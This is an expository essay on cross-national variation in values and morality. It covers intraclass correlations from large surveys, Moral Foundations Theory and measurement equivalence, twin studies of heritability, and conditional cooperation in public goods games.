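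Across many countries, the typical difference between two compatriots is √(1 − ICC) times the typical difference between two people from different countries. With an ICC of 0.10, the difference between compatriots is 95 per cent as large. If answers follow bell curves, a person's answer will then be closer to a random compatriot's than to a random foreigner's 52 per cent of the time.

### What the surveys found

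Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three datasets, each from a different questionnaire. The first covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries. The other two covered representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. According to Hanel and colleagues, country explained on average only 2 to 12 per cent of the variance in values. Only conformity values, such as obedience and self-discipline, looked like good candidates for values that members of a culture share.

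Fischer and Schwartz checked whether their results arose from people rating themselves against their neighbours, or from national habits in using rating scales, and concluded that neither explained them. Rating oneself against neighbours would hide differences between countries. For example, a person of average piety for their country might tick the middle of the scale whether that country was devout or secular.

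In *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) analysed 243 questions from the latest round of the World Values Survey, which 87,882 people in 59 countries had answered. The questions covered more than values in the narrow sense, and twenty judges sorted them by subject. On average, country accounted for 31 per cent of the variance in answers about sexuality, 26 per cent for religion, 17 per cent for both corruption and migration, 13 per cent for the economy and 9 per cent for science and technology. The importance of family varied very little between countries. Country never accounted for more than half of the variance, so even on sexuality and religion people differed more within countries than between them.

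The ranking of topics was much the same when the researchers grouped people by town, region or broad cultural zone. It changed more when they added a European survey, which gave Western countries more weight, and the two sets of figures correlated at only 0.60. An ICC depends on which countries are in the sample, so a survey of Scandinavia alone would produce lower figures than a survey of the world.

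For morality, Elbæk, Mitkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality*, analysed answers from 50,396 people in 67 countries. They used four measures:

- how central being moral is to a person's self-image
- how much weight the person gives to seven kinds of cooperation, such as helping relatives and returning favours
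- how wide a circle of beings the person thinks deserve moral concern
- how much of a day's median income the person would give to charity

Differences between individuals within countries accounted for 88 to 96 per cent of the variance in these measures. These figures come from models that adjusted for age, gender, social status and national inequality, so they are not quite raw ICCs. In the 28 countries whose samples were representative by age and gender, differences between countries accounted for a slightly smaller share of the variance in the first two measures and about the same share in the others.

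Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, report results from the Global Preferences Survey, which covered 80,000 people in 76 countries with about 90 per cent of the world's population. The survey used questions about choices as well as attitudes to measure patience, risk-taking, altruism, trust, and the readiness to return favours and to punish unfairness. For each trait, the team had selected the questions that best predicted how people behaved in experiments with real stakes. To measure patience, interviewers offered five imaginary choices between money today and a larger sum in a year, adjusting the later sum after each answer. A choice between two sums leaves less room for people to compare themselves with their neighbours. Even so, country accounted for only 7 to 13.5 per cent of the variance.

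The last two columns of the table are calculated from the country's share, and the final column assumes bell curves.

| Measure | Source | Country's share of variance | Cut in error from knowing the country | Chance that a compatriot's answer is closer than a foreigner's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | Palikot and colleagues | 31% | 17% | 56% |
| Religion | Palikot and colleagues | 26% | 14% | 55% |
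| Patience | Falk and colleagues | 13.5% | 7% | 53% |
| Moral self-image | Elbæk and colleagues | 12% | 6% | 52% |
| Science and technology | Palikot and colleagues | 9% | 5% | 52% |
| Punishing unfairness | Falk and colleagues | 7% | 4% | 51% |
| Circle of moral concern | Elbæk and colleagues | 4% | 2% | 51% |

### Why a low ICC is not agreement

A low ICC means only that country averages are close together compared with the spread of individuals, not that people everywhere hold much the same values. If 95 per cent of a large variance lies within countries, people in every country disagree with one another a great deal.

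The ICC alone cannot reveal whether most people endorse a value. In the invented examples below, two equally large countries answer yes or no.

| Endorse the value in country A | Endorse it in country B | ICC | Does a majority endorse it in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0 | Yes |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No |
| 99% | 80% | 0.10 | Yes |
| 66% | 34% | 0.10 | No |

In the first row nearly everyone agrees, and in the second each country is evenly split, but the ICC is zero in both. To show whether a value is a majority universal, researchers have to report the share of people in each country who endorse it. If people answered on a scale, readers also need the average and the standard deviation.

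*Burnout among psychotherapists*, a survey of therapists' values in 12 European countries, concludes from Fischer and Schwartz's results that country matters so little because people differ in their values wherever they come from. That is too sweeping for values to do with autonomy, competence and relationships with others, which Fischer and Schwartz found combined high importance with high consensus. These values are the best candidates for majority universals. Power and tradition rank lowest on average in more than 50 countries, but Borg, Bardi and Schwartz's maps of individuals show that some people put power near the top.

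A consistent average can imply little about individuals. Krys, Yeung and Haas found that in 98 per cent of the countries they studied, people on average saw family happiness as more ideal than personal happiness, and country accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variance. The preference is very nearly universal as an average, but its average size was only about 0.2 standard deviations. If that figure is relative to the spread of individual preferences, and these follow a bell curve, about 58 per cent of people lean towards family.

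A measure of overlap between groups has the same limitation as the ICC. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, compared groups on 22 social variables, using answers from 86,272 people. Science Trends' *People from different countries age groups and with different formal education level* explains the measure with British and Polish respondents, whose answers overlapped by about 86 per cent, meaning that about 86 in every 100 British answers had a matching Polish one. But if half of each country supported a policy and half opposed it, the overlap would be 100 per cent, and a random Briton and a random Pole would still disagree half the time.

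### The same value in different situations

People who give a value the same rating may have different behaviour in mind. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in north-east Brazil, south-west India and south Wales to describe situations in which particular values mattered. They expected the answers to reflect local conditions, so that "protecting the environment" might mean saving water where it is scarce and recycling where that is easy.

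The researchers found several differences between the countries and wide variation within each. In a second study, 677 people matched examples of behaviour to values, and they could do this even when only people from another country had come up with the example. The participants seemed to share the abstract meaning of the values, though different examples came to mind first. All three samples were educated and fairly well off, and the researchers struggled to interpret some of the Indian answers. The study is therefore better evidence that such differences exist than of how large they are.

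These differences can affect what people support. Hanel and colleagues cite research in which people in Turkey valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported gender equality less. In most of the European countries, people who valued equality more also tended to support gender equality more, but in Turkey they tended to support it slightly less. A low ICC for the word "equality" is therefore poor evidence that countries agree about what equality requires.

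### Measurement error

Some of the variance within countries comes from random errors in people's answers rather than from disagreement. These errors nearly cancel out in a national average, so they hardly affect the variance between countries.

To correct for this, researchers can divide the ICC by the reliability of the measure. With a reliability of 0.7, noise makes up 30 per cent of the total variance, and an ICC of 0.10 becomes 0.10/0.7, or 0.14. Knowing a person's country would then cut the error in predicting their true score by 7 per cent instead of 5.

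Falk and colleagues estimated how much such a correction could raise the share of variance that lies between countries. When people answer questions like the team's twice, their two sets of answers typically correlate at 0.5 to 0.6, and correcting for this would nearly double the share. Assuming a correlation of 0.33, which the team considers very conservative, would triple it. For patience, the share would then rise from 13.5 to 41 per cent, so most of the variance would still lie within countries.

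Other errors make countries look more different than they are. If a translation makes a question sound harsher in one language, or if people in one country prefer the ends of the scale, the national average shifts. Such errors count as variance between countries, and dividing by the reliability makes them larger, so the corrected ICC is not always closer to the truth.

### Many small differences

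An ICC usually describes one question or scale at a time, but a culture might be a distinctive combination of many small tendencies. Suppose the averages of two countries differ by 0.35 standard deviations, which corresponds to the 86 per cent overlap between British and Polish answers. Guessing a person's country from one answer would then be right 57 per cent of the time. With *k* independent questions that each have a gap of *d* standard deviations, the accuracy is Φ(*d*√*k*/2). For gaps of 0.35, it reaches 71 per cent with 10 questions, 87 per cent with 40 and 96 per cent with 100. Answers to real questions are correlated, so accuracy would rise more slowly, but it could still become high. *Machine Learning Culture* (2025) proposes using such classification to explore cultural differences without starting from a theory such as individualism versus collectivism.

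In the Global Preferences Survey, people in sub-Saharan Africa were on average more willing to take risks and less trusting than people elsewhere, while people in the United States, Canada and Australia were more patient and more trusting. For each trait, about four in five of the 2,850 pairs of countries differed significantly. A significant difference can be small, however. With a thousand people per country, a gap of 0.12 standard deviations is significant even at the strict level the team used, and two bell curves that close together overlap by 95 per cent.

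A long questionnaire may reveal which country someone is from, even if countries differ only slightly on each question. Predicting someone's answers from their country is much harder. If 10 per cent of the variance in each answer lies between countries (an ICC of 0.10), knowing the country reduces the error on each answer by about 5 per cent, however many answers there are to predict. Over 100 independent questions, a person's answers would be closer overall to a compatriot's than to a foreigner's about 72 per cent of the time, but typically only about 5 per cent closer.

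### Whether the balance has changed

Patricia Greenfield, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, accepts that values now vary more within countries than between them, but doubts that this was always so. In *Sociodemographic Differences Within Countries Produce Variable Cultural Values* (2013), she argues that values adapt to conditions such as wealth, schooling and city life, which vary greatly within a country. She expects that differences between countries shrank as nearly all of them urbanised and built school systems, while rising inequality and individualism made values more varied within countries. She thinks Fischer and Schwartz would probably have got a different result a few decades earlier.

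*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed answers to 40 questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries, collected between 1981 and 2022. Country averages moved apart on 27 of the questions, especially those about tolerance and obedience. The spread of answers within countries rose in some places and fell in others, with no general trend. The share of the variance that lies between countries has therefore probably grown on these questions, the opposite of what Greenfield predicted.

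The largest change was in whether people think homosexuality is justifiable. The standard deviation of the country averages rose by 141 per cent, multiplying the variance between countries by 5.8. If the variance within countries had stayed the same, this would have raised an ICC from 0.07 to 0.30. The mix of countries surveyed changed over the years, but the general divergence also appeared in a fixed set of 33 countries between the 1990s and the 2000s, and then levelled off.

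In the first surveys, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest, 18 per cent of Australians and 49 per cent of Pakistanis did. In a sample of just these two countries, weighted equally, the ICC rises from 0.005 to 0.11. The latest gap would be obvious to anyone who moved from one country to the other, so countries can differ conspicuously even when the ICC is about 0.10.

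Greenfield's theory also covers the last two centuries, and surveys that began in 1981 cannot test it for most of that time. Part of her explanation fits the survey data, since countries with similar incomes tended to have similar values throughout the survey years. But growing richer did not make countries' values alike. Average income roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, and the gap between them in acceptance of homosexuality grew by half.

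### Whether culture consists of shared values

Many psychologists have defined culture as a system of meanings and values that the members of a society share. That definition is hard to defend if people from the same country disagree about values almost as much as people from different continents do. Schwartz drew this conclusion in *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture in Light of Empirical Findings*, the article to which Greenfield was replying.

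His solution was to locate culture in institutions instead of in people's heads. On this view, a society's culture is a set of values that underlies its laws, schools, markets and media. People feel pressure from these institutions but respond according to their own temperaments and experiences. A country can therefore have a competitive culture even if many of its inhabitants dislike competition.

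This makes national culture compatible with the low ICCs, but it means that a country's culture is better evidence of the pressures on a person than of what the person wants. It also creates a measurement problem, because Schwartz estimates a society's culture by averaging individuals' values, assuming that their personal differences cancel out and the influence of shared institutions remains. Evidence from the institutions themselves, such as laws and schoolbooks, would test the theory more directly.

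Greenfield thinks groups share values, but she prefers not to treat nations as those groups. She expects people with similar education, wealth and histories to have similar values, whether or not they live in the same country. The overlap study gives this limited support at best. Nationality was a weak predictor, but according to Science Trends, groups from different countries still overlapped less than groups of different ages or levels of education did. Greenfield could reply that comparing people by education alone does not test her view, because her groups also share similar wealth and histories.

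Some members of a society may share its culture more fully than others. *Cultural Normativity Index* (Vader, 2025) scores people by how closely their beliefs, values, norms and personality match their society's average. The higher a person's score, the better the average should describe them. But calculating the score requires the person's own answers, so it cannot identify in advance who is close to the average.

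## Shared moral values and the weight each person gives them

People can share moral values but give them different weight. Suppose two sisters learn that their brother is a thief, and one reports him while the other hides him. Both may believe that people should help their relatives and that stealing is wrong, but disagree about which matters more. A moral value could therefore be universal even though people in every country answer moral questions very differently. The best evidence that values are shared comes from descriptions of whole societies, and most of the evidence about how people weigh them comes from questionnaires.

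### Seven kinds of cooperation

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They took seven kinds of cooperation from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Three are helping relatives, helping one's group and returning favours. The other four settle conflicts without an all-out fight: rivals can display bravery, defer to a superior, divide what they both want, or respect the claim of whoever had it first. The theory predicts that people everywhere will consider all seven morally good.

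The researchers searched ethnographies of 60 societies. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of reliable description, and a trained ethnographer had stayed there for more than a year. The researchers used index headings and keywords to find 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, from 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009. Coders decided whether each paragraph described any of the seven behaviours as good (for example, as a duty or a virtue) or as bad. They counted even a mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval.

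Two authors coded everything, and a third person who did not know the hypothesis coded the 1,426 paragraphs the first two had found relevant. The two sets of codes agreed moderately well, except on dividing disputed resources, where the third coder had counted any kind of sharing. The three then discussed the differences until they agreed.

Of the 962 observations, 961 were approving. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated. Seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk as respecting property.

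The last column of the table is calculated from the number of societies with evidence. It gives the largest share of the world's societies that could disapprove of the behaviour and still be consistent with this result at 95 per cent confidence, if those with evidence were a random and independent sample.

| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval | Share of the 60 | Share of all societies that could still disapprove |
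|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | 90% | 5% |
| Helping relatives | 47 | 78% | 6% |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 73% | 7% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 | 72% | 7% |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 58% | 8% |
| Bravery | 32 | 53% | 9% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | 15% | 28% |

Where the researchers did not find one of the seven values in a society, it was mostly because the ethnographies did not mention it. Ethnographers had not set out to record these values, and the researchers found more of them in better-documented societies. The evidence on fair division is thin because the coders counted only cases in which dividing something settled or prevented a dispute.

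Approval was also easier to find than disapproval. Words such as "brave" and "loyal" imply praise, and an ethnographer whose hosts scorned risk-taking would probably have called it reckless rather than brave. Some counterexamples can also be explained within the theory, because people may condemn one form of cooperation when it gets in the way of a larger one, as when thieves are loyal to each other. Even so, a society that generally despised people for helping their relatives would have stood out, and the researchers found none.

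In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the search to 256 societies. They compiled a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven values and used a computer to count those words in ethnographic passages about morality. Again they found most of the values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences by region and by how people made a living. A computer can count words in far more text than human coders can read, but the count doesn't show whether a passage describes a rule or says that everybody ignores it.

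Both studies support universals at the level of societies. One paragraph was enough for a society to count as holding a value, and an ethnographer who writes that the Bemba of Zambia deeply respect their elders is summarising what some of them said and did. One Bemba man who didn't respect the elders would not have changed that description. Ethnographers probably recorded what most people accepted, or at least claimed to accept, so these values may well be majority universals, but nobody counted how many people held them. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that they could code only whether a value was present, not how strongly people held it or how much they differed. They also note that Brown's book provides no data for the moral universals it lists.

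In a comment published with the article, the psychologist Paul Bloom mentions utilitarian friends who deny that family ties have any special moral weight, and anarchist communities that would reject deference to superiors. He asks whether such people are a problem for the theory. They are counterexamples to the claim that every person endorses all seven values, though they don't undermine a claim about societies.

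Societies also seemed to rank the values differently. Some put family before the group, and others put the group first. The coders found 18 more passages in which two of the values conflicted, half of them involving family and group. The ethnographies could not show how individuals resolve such conflicts.

### Moral foundations

Psychologists have mostly studied moral differences between individuals through Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph introduced in 2004. According to the theory, people are born prepared to develop quick emotional reactions to behaviour such as cruelty, cheating and betrayal. Its proponents compare the newborn mind to the first draft of a book, which culture and experience then revise.

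*Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, repeats the five tests that a concern must pass to count as a foundation. People must commonly use it to judge others, even when they are not involved. It must also trigger automatic feelings, occur widely across cultures, show signs of innate preparation and fit an established evolutionary model. The cross-cultural test explicitly does not require the concern to be universal. The theory is therefore about a widely available capacity, and is not refuted by a person who cares nothing about purity.

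The original five foundations were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In 2023 Atari and colleagues split fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match people's contributions). They wrote 116 statements and cut them to 36, six per foundation, over several rounds of testing in 25 populations. People rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well), and their score for a foundation is the average of its six ratings. One care statement is "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue." One equality statement is that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money, and one purity statement is about admiring people who remain virgins until marriage.

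The main test covered 3,902 people in 19 countries, about 205 in each. The six-part structure fitted their answers well overall, and it later fitted those of 1,099 people in Turkey. But the relationships between the foundations varied between countries. In the United Arab Emirates, people who valued equality more also tended to value proportionality more, with a correlation of 0.47, while in Belgium the correlation was −0.04. Knowing a person's equality score would reduce the error in predicting their proportionality score by about 12 per cent in the Emirates and by almost nothing in Belgium.

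Earlier research, mostly on Americans, divided the foundations into "individualizing" ones (care and fairness), which protect individuals, and "binding" ones (loyalty, authority and purity), which hold groups together. Atari and colleagues looked for such clusters in the 19 countries and found that all six foundations formed a single cluster in 16 of them. Care and equality stood apart in Ireland and New Zealand, as they did in the United States. In Peru, equality was grouped with purity. Knowing that someone cares little about purity may therefore help predict their other moral concerns in the United States, but the same prediction could fail in Peru.

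### Whether two people's scores mean the same thing

Suppose a person's answer to a statement is

answer = *τ* + *λθ* + error

where *θ* is how much the person cares about purity, *λ* is how strongly the statement reflects that concern, and *τ* is how readily people agree with the statement for other reasons. Let *λ* = 1 in two countries, but *τ* = 1 in the first and 1.8 in the second, perhaps because a translator chose a gentler word. Two people with *θ* = 2 would then answer 3 and 3.8 on average, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the second cares more about purity.

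A questionnaire has measurement equivalence if this does not happen. Researchers test first whether the statements form the same clusters in each population, then whether *λ* is the same, and finally whether *τ* is. A questionnaire must pass the second test before researchers can compare correlations across populations, and the third before they can compare average scores.

The five-part model behind the older Moral Foundations Questionnaire often failed to fit people's answers. Students in 27 countries took the 20-item version, and in all nine of the countries analysed first, the model produced at least one correlation between foundations greater than 1. This is impossible, and usually means that the model separates things that people did not distinguish in their answers. Burak Doğruyol and colleagues found that the structure held when they compared Western with non-Western societies, but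 Atari and colleagues object to sorting the world into two groups.

For the new questionnaire, Atari and colleagues used a method that tolerates some differences between countries. By convention, scores count as comparable if no more than 25 per cent of the values of *τ* (or *λ*) differ. For *τ*, the figures were 5 per cent for care, 11 for proportionality, 17 for authority, 22 for equality and 25 for loyalty, just within the limit. Purity exceeded it, at 40 per cent. The most problematic statement was that the human body should be treated like a temple.

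It is therefore risky to conclude that a Saudi who scores 4 on purity cares more about it than a Chilean who scores 3. Comparing two Chileans is safer, but groups within a country can also read a question differently. Don Davis and colleagues found that Black and White American students with the same underlying concern could give different answers on the older questionnaire. The tests also treat *τ* and *λ* as the same for everyone in a group. If a devout woman and her secular neighbour understand "temple" differently, comparing national samples won't reveal the difference.

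Countries also appear to differ more on purity than on any other foundation. Country accounts for about 10 per cent of the variance in equality, 14 per cent in care and 30 per cent in purity, as calculated from the published averages and spreads. The figures for equality and care are similar to those for other moral measures across 67 countries, while the figure for purity may partly reflect differences in how people read the statements. Religion seems to matter even more, since Muslims averaged 3.9 on purity, Christians 3.2 and people without a religion 2.5. But most of the Muslims lived in a few countries, so the effects of religion and country are hard to separate.

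### How many people put care and fairness first

*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) combined three international surveys that used the older questionnaire, with about 22,500 participants. In every society, people on average relied more on harm and fairness than on loyalty, authority and purity. This pattern looks like a strong candidate for a moral universal.

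However, this universal holds for the average of each society, and the researchers' own theory shows that it might imply little about individuals. They model each society as a mixture of moral liberals, who respond only to individualizing arguments, and moral conservatives, who respond equally to both kinds. In one simulated society, where a third of the members are liberals, the average would favour arguments about harm and fairness even though the other two-thirds have no such preference.

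The result also depends on what counts as fairness. The new questionnaire has questions about equal incomes rather than the general principle that people should be treated fairly, which almost anyone can accept. In all 19 countries that Atari and colleagues surveyed, equality had a lower average score than both loyalty and authority. If care and equality represent the individualizing side, their combined average exceeds that of the three binding foundations in only 7 countries. If fairness is instead the average of equality and proportionality, the individualizing side has the higher average in 12 countries. The exceptions are Egypt, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Peru, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

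The average score for care was higher than that for purity in all 19 countries, but in Mexico and Peru it was lower than those for both loyalty and authority. The estimates below use the published figures to show roughly how many people score higher on care than on another foundation. They assume that scores follow a bell curve and that the correlation between the two scores is 0.3. Any correlation from 0 to 0.6 would change the estimates by at most 7 percentage points.

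| Country | Score higher on care than on authority | Score higher on care than on purity |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 70% | 93% |
| Japan | 66% | 68% |
| Egypt | 60% | 60% |
| Nigeria | 56% | 73% |
| Mexico | 42% | 84% |
| Peru | 41% | 75% |

Scoring higher on care than on purity may thus be a majority universal, but large minorities in Egypt and Japan probably score higher on purity. Random errors in the answers pull these estimates towards 50 per cent, so the true majorities could be larger.

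A deeper problem with ranking a person's concerns this way is that the result depends on how demanding the statements are. It is easy to agree that compassion is a virtue, while admiring virginity until marriage is a more specific commitment. With milder purity statements, more people would have scored higher on purity than on care, even if their values were the same.

Asking people to choose avoids most of this problem. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, gave 25,422 people in 90 societies nine dilemmas in which an individualizing concern conflicted with a binding one. In one, someone must either cause another person pain or be disloyal to their kin. People could answer that either choice was "definitely" or "probably" right, or say they could not tell. To rank the societies, the researchers used the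 answers to estimate a score for each one. The same answers could show what share of people in each society usually puts the individual first, although more than half of the participants were students and the average age was 27.

### A shared pattern with different weights

An experiment in Africa gives better evidence about individuals because each person judged many cases. Joshua Rottman and Liane Young had found that Americans condemn harmful acts more when they are more severe, but condemn impure acts almost equally whether they are mild or severe. Adetula, Forscher and colleagues repeated the test with 783 people in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Tanzania (*The Evaluation of Harm and Purity Transgressions in Africans*, 2026). Participants rated how wrong 32 acts were from 0 to 100, each in a mild and a severe version. One act was throwing a small or a large rock at a farm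 animal, and another was building a tiny or a huge house on sacred ground.

Severity raised the average rating from 79 to 85 for harmful acts, but only from 86.6 to 87.5 for impure acts. The statistical model estimated the difference between these increases at 4.6 points. It also estimated how much each effect varied from person to person, after allowing for random error. The average effect and this variation are the *m* and *s* in the prevalence formula Φ(*m*/*s*), so we can estimate how many people show each effect if we assume that it follows a bell curve across people.

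| Effect | Average size, in points | Spread between people (standard deviation) | Estimated share of people who show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe acts are worse than mild ones | 3.2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| Severity matters more for harm than for impurity | 4.6 | 2.1 | 99% |
| Impure acts are worse than harmful ones | 5.1 | 6.8 | 77% |

If these estimates are right, nearly everyone in the sample followed the same pattern in responding to severity, but people differed widely in which kind of offence they considered worse. The average difference between the kinds of offence is uncertain, because another set of acts could easily have produced no difference or reversed it.

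The figure of 99 per cent may be too high. Many ratings of impure acts were already near the top of the scale, which left little room for severity to raise them. The American ratings were lower on average and showed a larger effect, so this limit probably does not explain the whole pattern. The sample was also mostly urban and educated, and the researchers excluded 457 of the 1,240 people for failing an attention check, though including them gave similar results.

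More than a third of those who answered a question about the acts did not think the acts were among the most important moral issues. These respondents named other issues, including corruption, kidnapping, ritual killing, domestic violence, disrespect and envy. Researchers who choose their questions in one society can find a pattern that people elsewhere share and still miss what those people care about most.

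### Whether a person's scores last

The weight a person gives each moral value is harder to learn if it changes over time. Kevin Smith and colleagues (2017) gave moral foundations questions to Australian twins around 2008 and again around 2010. They found that individuals' scores changed substantially, and that these changes did little to explain changes in political attitudes. They concluded that moral foundations were neither stable nor heritable in the way the theory seemed to require.

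Haidt had reviewed an earlier version of the article for another journal, and he published his review online as *Are moral foundations heritable?* when the study came out. He praises the design but argues that the first survey hardly measured moral foundations. It used two questions for each foundation, and his team had dropped three of the ten because they worked badly. He checked the same ten questions in older data from 28,596 people. Their average reliability was 0.53, compared with 0.71 for the 20-question version that the twins answered the second time.

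Unreliable measures make people's moral concerns look less stable than they are. If everyone's concerns stayed the same, the expected correlation between the two surveys, given their reliabilities, would be √(0.53 × 0.71), or about 0.61. A researcher who expected a correlation close to 1 would wrongly conclude that people had changed a great deal. Only a correlation well below 0.61 would be evidence that their concerns had shifted.

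Smith and colleagues had defended the short version by showing that its scores correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with those from the longer one. Haidt replied that the longer version contained the same two questions, so the scores were bound to correlate. When he filled four columns with random digits and correlated the average of the first two with the average of all four, he got 0.74. The overlap alone could therefore explain the lowest correlations Smith and colleagues reported, but not one as high as 0.88.

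Haidt's criticism removes the evidence that the scores are unstable without showing that they are stable. He also argues that a person's political identity can change while their moral foundations stay the same. In 2019, Peter Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Smith reported, using several sets of data, that political ideology predicted later changes in moral foundations better than the foundations predicted changes in ideology. If so, people may have learned some of their questionnaire answers from their political side.

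### Heritability

Twin studies estimate heritability, the genetic share of the variation in a trait, by comparing two kinds of twins. Identical twins share practically all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If *r*₁ is the correlation between identical twins and *r*₂ the correlation between fraternal twins, the simplest estimate is

heritability = 2(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

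With correlations of 0.5 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins, heritability is 40 per cent. The family environment that twins share accounts for another 10 per cent of the variation, and the remaining half comes from experiences they do not share and from measurement error.

Smith and colleagues found little evidence that moral foundations were heritable. Measurement noise may explain this too, because apparent heritability equals true heritability multiplied by the reliability of the questions. A true heritability of 40 per cent would appear as 21 per cent with the first set of questions and 28 per cent with the second, and small effects are hard to detect in a twin sample of ordinary size.

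Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates (2022) reached the opposite conclusion from two samples totalling 2,020 twins. They estimated what related scores had in common, which excludes much of the noise in the separate scores. Heritability was 49 per cent for the individualizing concerns and 66 per cent for the binding ones. Smith and Hatemi (2020) also found significant heritability when they measured answers to moral dilemmas instead of moral foundations, and Bates has reported it for utilitarian attitudes. The evidence now favours some genetic influence on moral differences, and the questions used probably contributed a lot to the early null result.

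The exact percentages are less certain. The method assumes that the environmental influences on a trait are no more similar for identical twins than for fraternal twins. But people may treat identical twins more alike, and the twins may spend more time together and talk each other into the same opinions. If this added 0.1 to their correlation in the example, the true heritability would be 20 per cent, not 40. The method can also underestimate heritability when people marry partners with similar morals, because their fraternal twins then share more of the relevant genes than it assumes.

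Even a perfect heritability estimate would not show whether everyone has a given moral concern, because it reflects only differences between people. Suppose twins' scores for care range from 3 to 5, and a researcher subtracts two points from each score. Everyone valued care according to the original scores, and nobody values it much according to the new ones, but the correlations between twins are unchanged, and so is the heritability. A heritability of 66 per cent for the binding concerns is therefore compatible with everyone having them to different degrees, and also with many people lacking them.

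To find out whether anyone lacks a moral concern, researchers would have to study closely the people who score lowest on it. A low fairness score on a questionnaire might mean that someone does not care about fairness, or only that they disagree with the statement about equal incomes. Observing whether these people act fairly when it costs them money would help distinguish the two explanations.

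## Differences between individuals in cooperation and fairness

Reciprocity, cooperation and a concept of fairness are on Brown's list, and Curry's team found approval of helping one's group and returning favours in most of the societies they searched. But ethnographers usually record what a society does or praises. Economic games can show whether each player acts fairly when it costs them money, and players differ widely, even among students at the same university.

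### The public goods game

In a public goods game, the members of a group decide how much of their own money to put into a fund that benefits them all. In the version that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) used for *Are people conditionally cooperative*, each of four players receives 20 tokens, which are worth real money. Every token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to each player, whoever contributed it:

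payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions

A player who contributes a token therefore loses 0.6 tokens, and the other three gain 1.2 between them. Each player ends up with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and 20 if nobody contributes. But a player who keeps everything while the others contribute everything ends up with 44, and the others get 24 each. A player earns most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

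A single contribution says little about a player's motives. Someone who gives nothing may be selfish, or may expect the others to give nothing. The researchers therefore used the strategy method, which asks people what they would do in every situation that could arise:

1. Each player chooses an ordinary contribution without knowing what the others will do.
2. Each player fills in a table with 21 entries, stating what they would contribute if the other three gave 0 tokens on average, 1 token, and so on up to 20.
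3. A die picks one player in each group. That player contributes whatever their table says, and the other three make their ordinary contributions.

Suppose three players contribute 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the fourth player has entered 5 in the table for an average of 6. The fund holds 23 tokens and pays each player 9.2. The first three end up with 25.2, 23.2 and 21.2 tokens, and the fourth with 24.2. Any entry in the table might determine a player's contribution, so players had a reason to take all of them seriously. They also knew they would play only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

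Forty-four students at the University of Zurich took part. On average, they offered more when the others gave more, but only half of them (22) followed this pattern, which economists call conditional cooperation. Only four of those 22 matched the others token for token, while the other 18 mostly gave somewhat less than the others did. Thirteen students were free riders, who entered zero in all 21 places. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less and less, which produced a hump-shaped pattern. The remaining three fit none of these descriptions.

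This mixture can explain why cooperation usually declines when people play repeatedly. Suppose three players each give 90 per cent of what the other members gave on average in the previous round, and the fourth gives nothing. If the three each give 10 tokens in the first round, they each give 6 in the second, 3.6 in the third and less than one in the sixth. If all four players followed the 90 per cent rule, each would still give 5.9 tokens in the sixth round.

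*Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) describes the decline in cooperation as "remarkably consistent across cultures", although the level of cooperation varies. The decline is a group-level finding, and many group members may have preferred to keep cooperating. Stronger reciprocity can even reduce cooperation. According to *Reciprocity or community* (2021), American students reacted more strongly than Icelandic students to free riders in their groups, and this was associated with lower cooperation.

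### How the mixture varies between countries

In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) combined 17 replications of the Zurich experiment, with more than 7,000 individual observations. They tightened the definitions of the types because research teams had classified similar tables differently. Conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but very few people gave a fixed amount above the minimum whatever the others did.

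Most of these people lived in rich Western countries. In *The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies*, Weber, Beranek and colleagues (2021) compared 20 Western samples with five from elsewhere. On average, 59 per cent of people in the Western samples were conditional cooperators, compared with 51 per cent in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of free riders was 12 per cent in one set of samples and 21 per cent in the other, but the paper's wording and figures are inconsistent about which set had more.

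Weber and colleagues also ran the experiment themselves with 360 students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey. Conditional cooperators were the most common type in all four samples and made up a similar share of each. The shares of the less common types varied more.

| Pattern | United States | Britain | Morocco | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the others exactly | 12% | 10% | 4% | 3% |
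| Hump-shaped | 23% | 18% | 29% | 7% |
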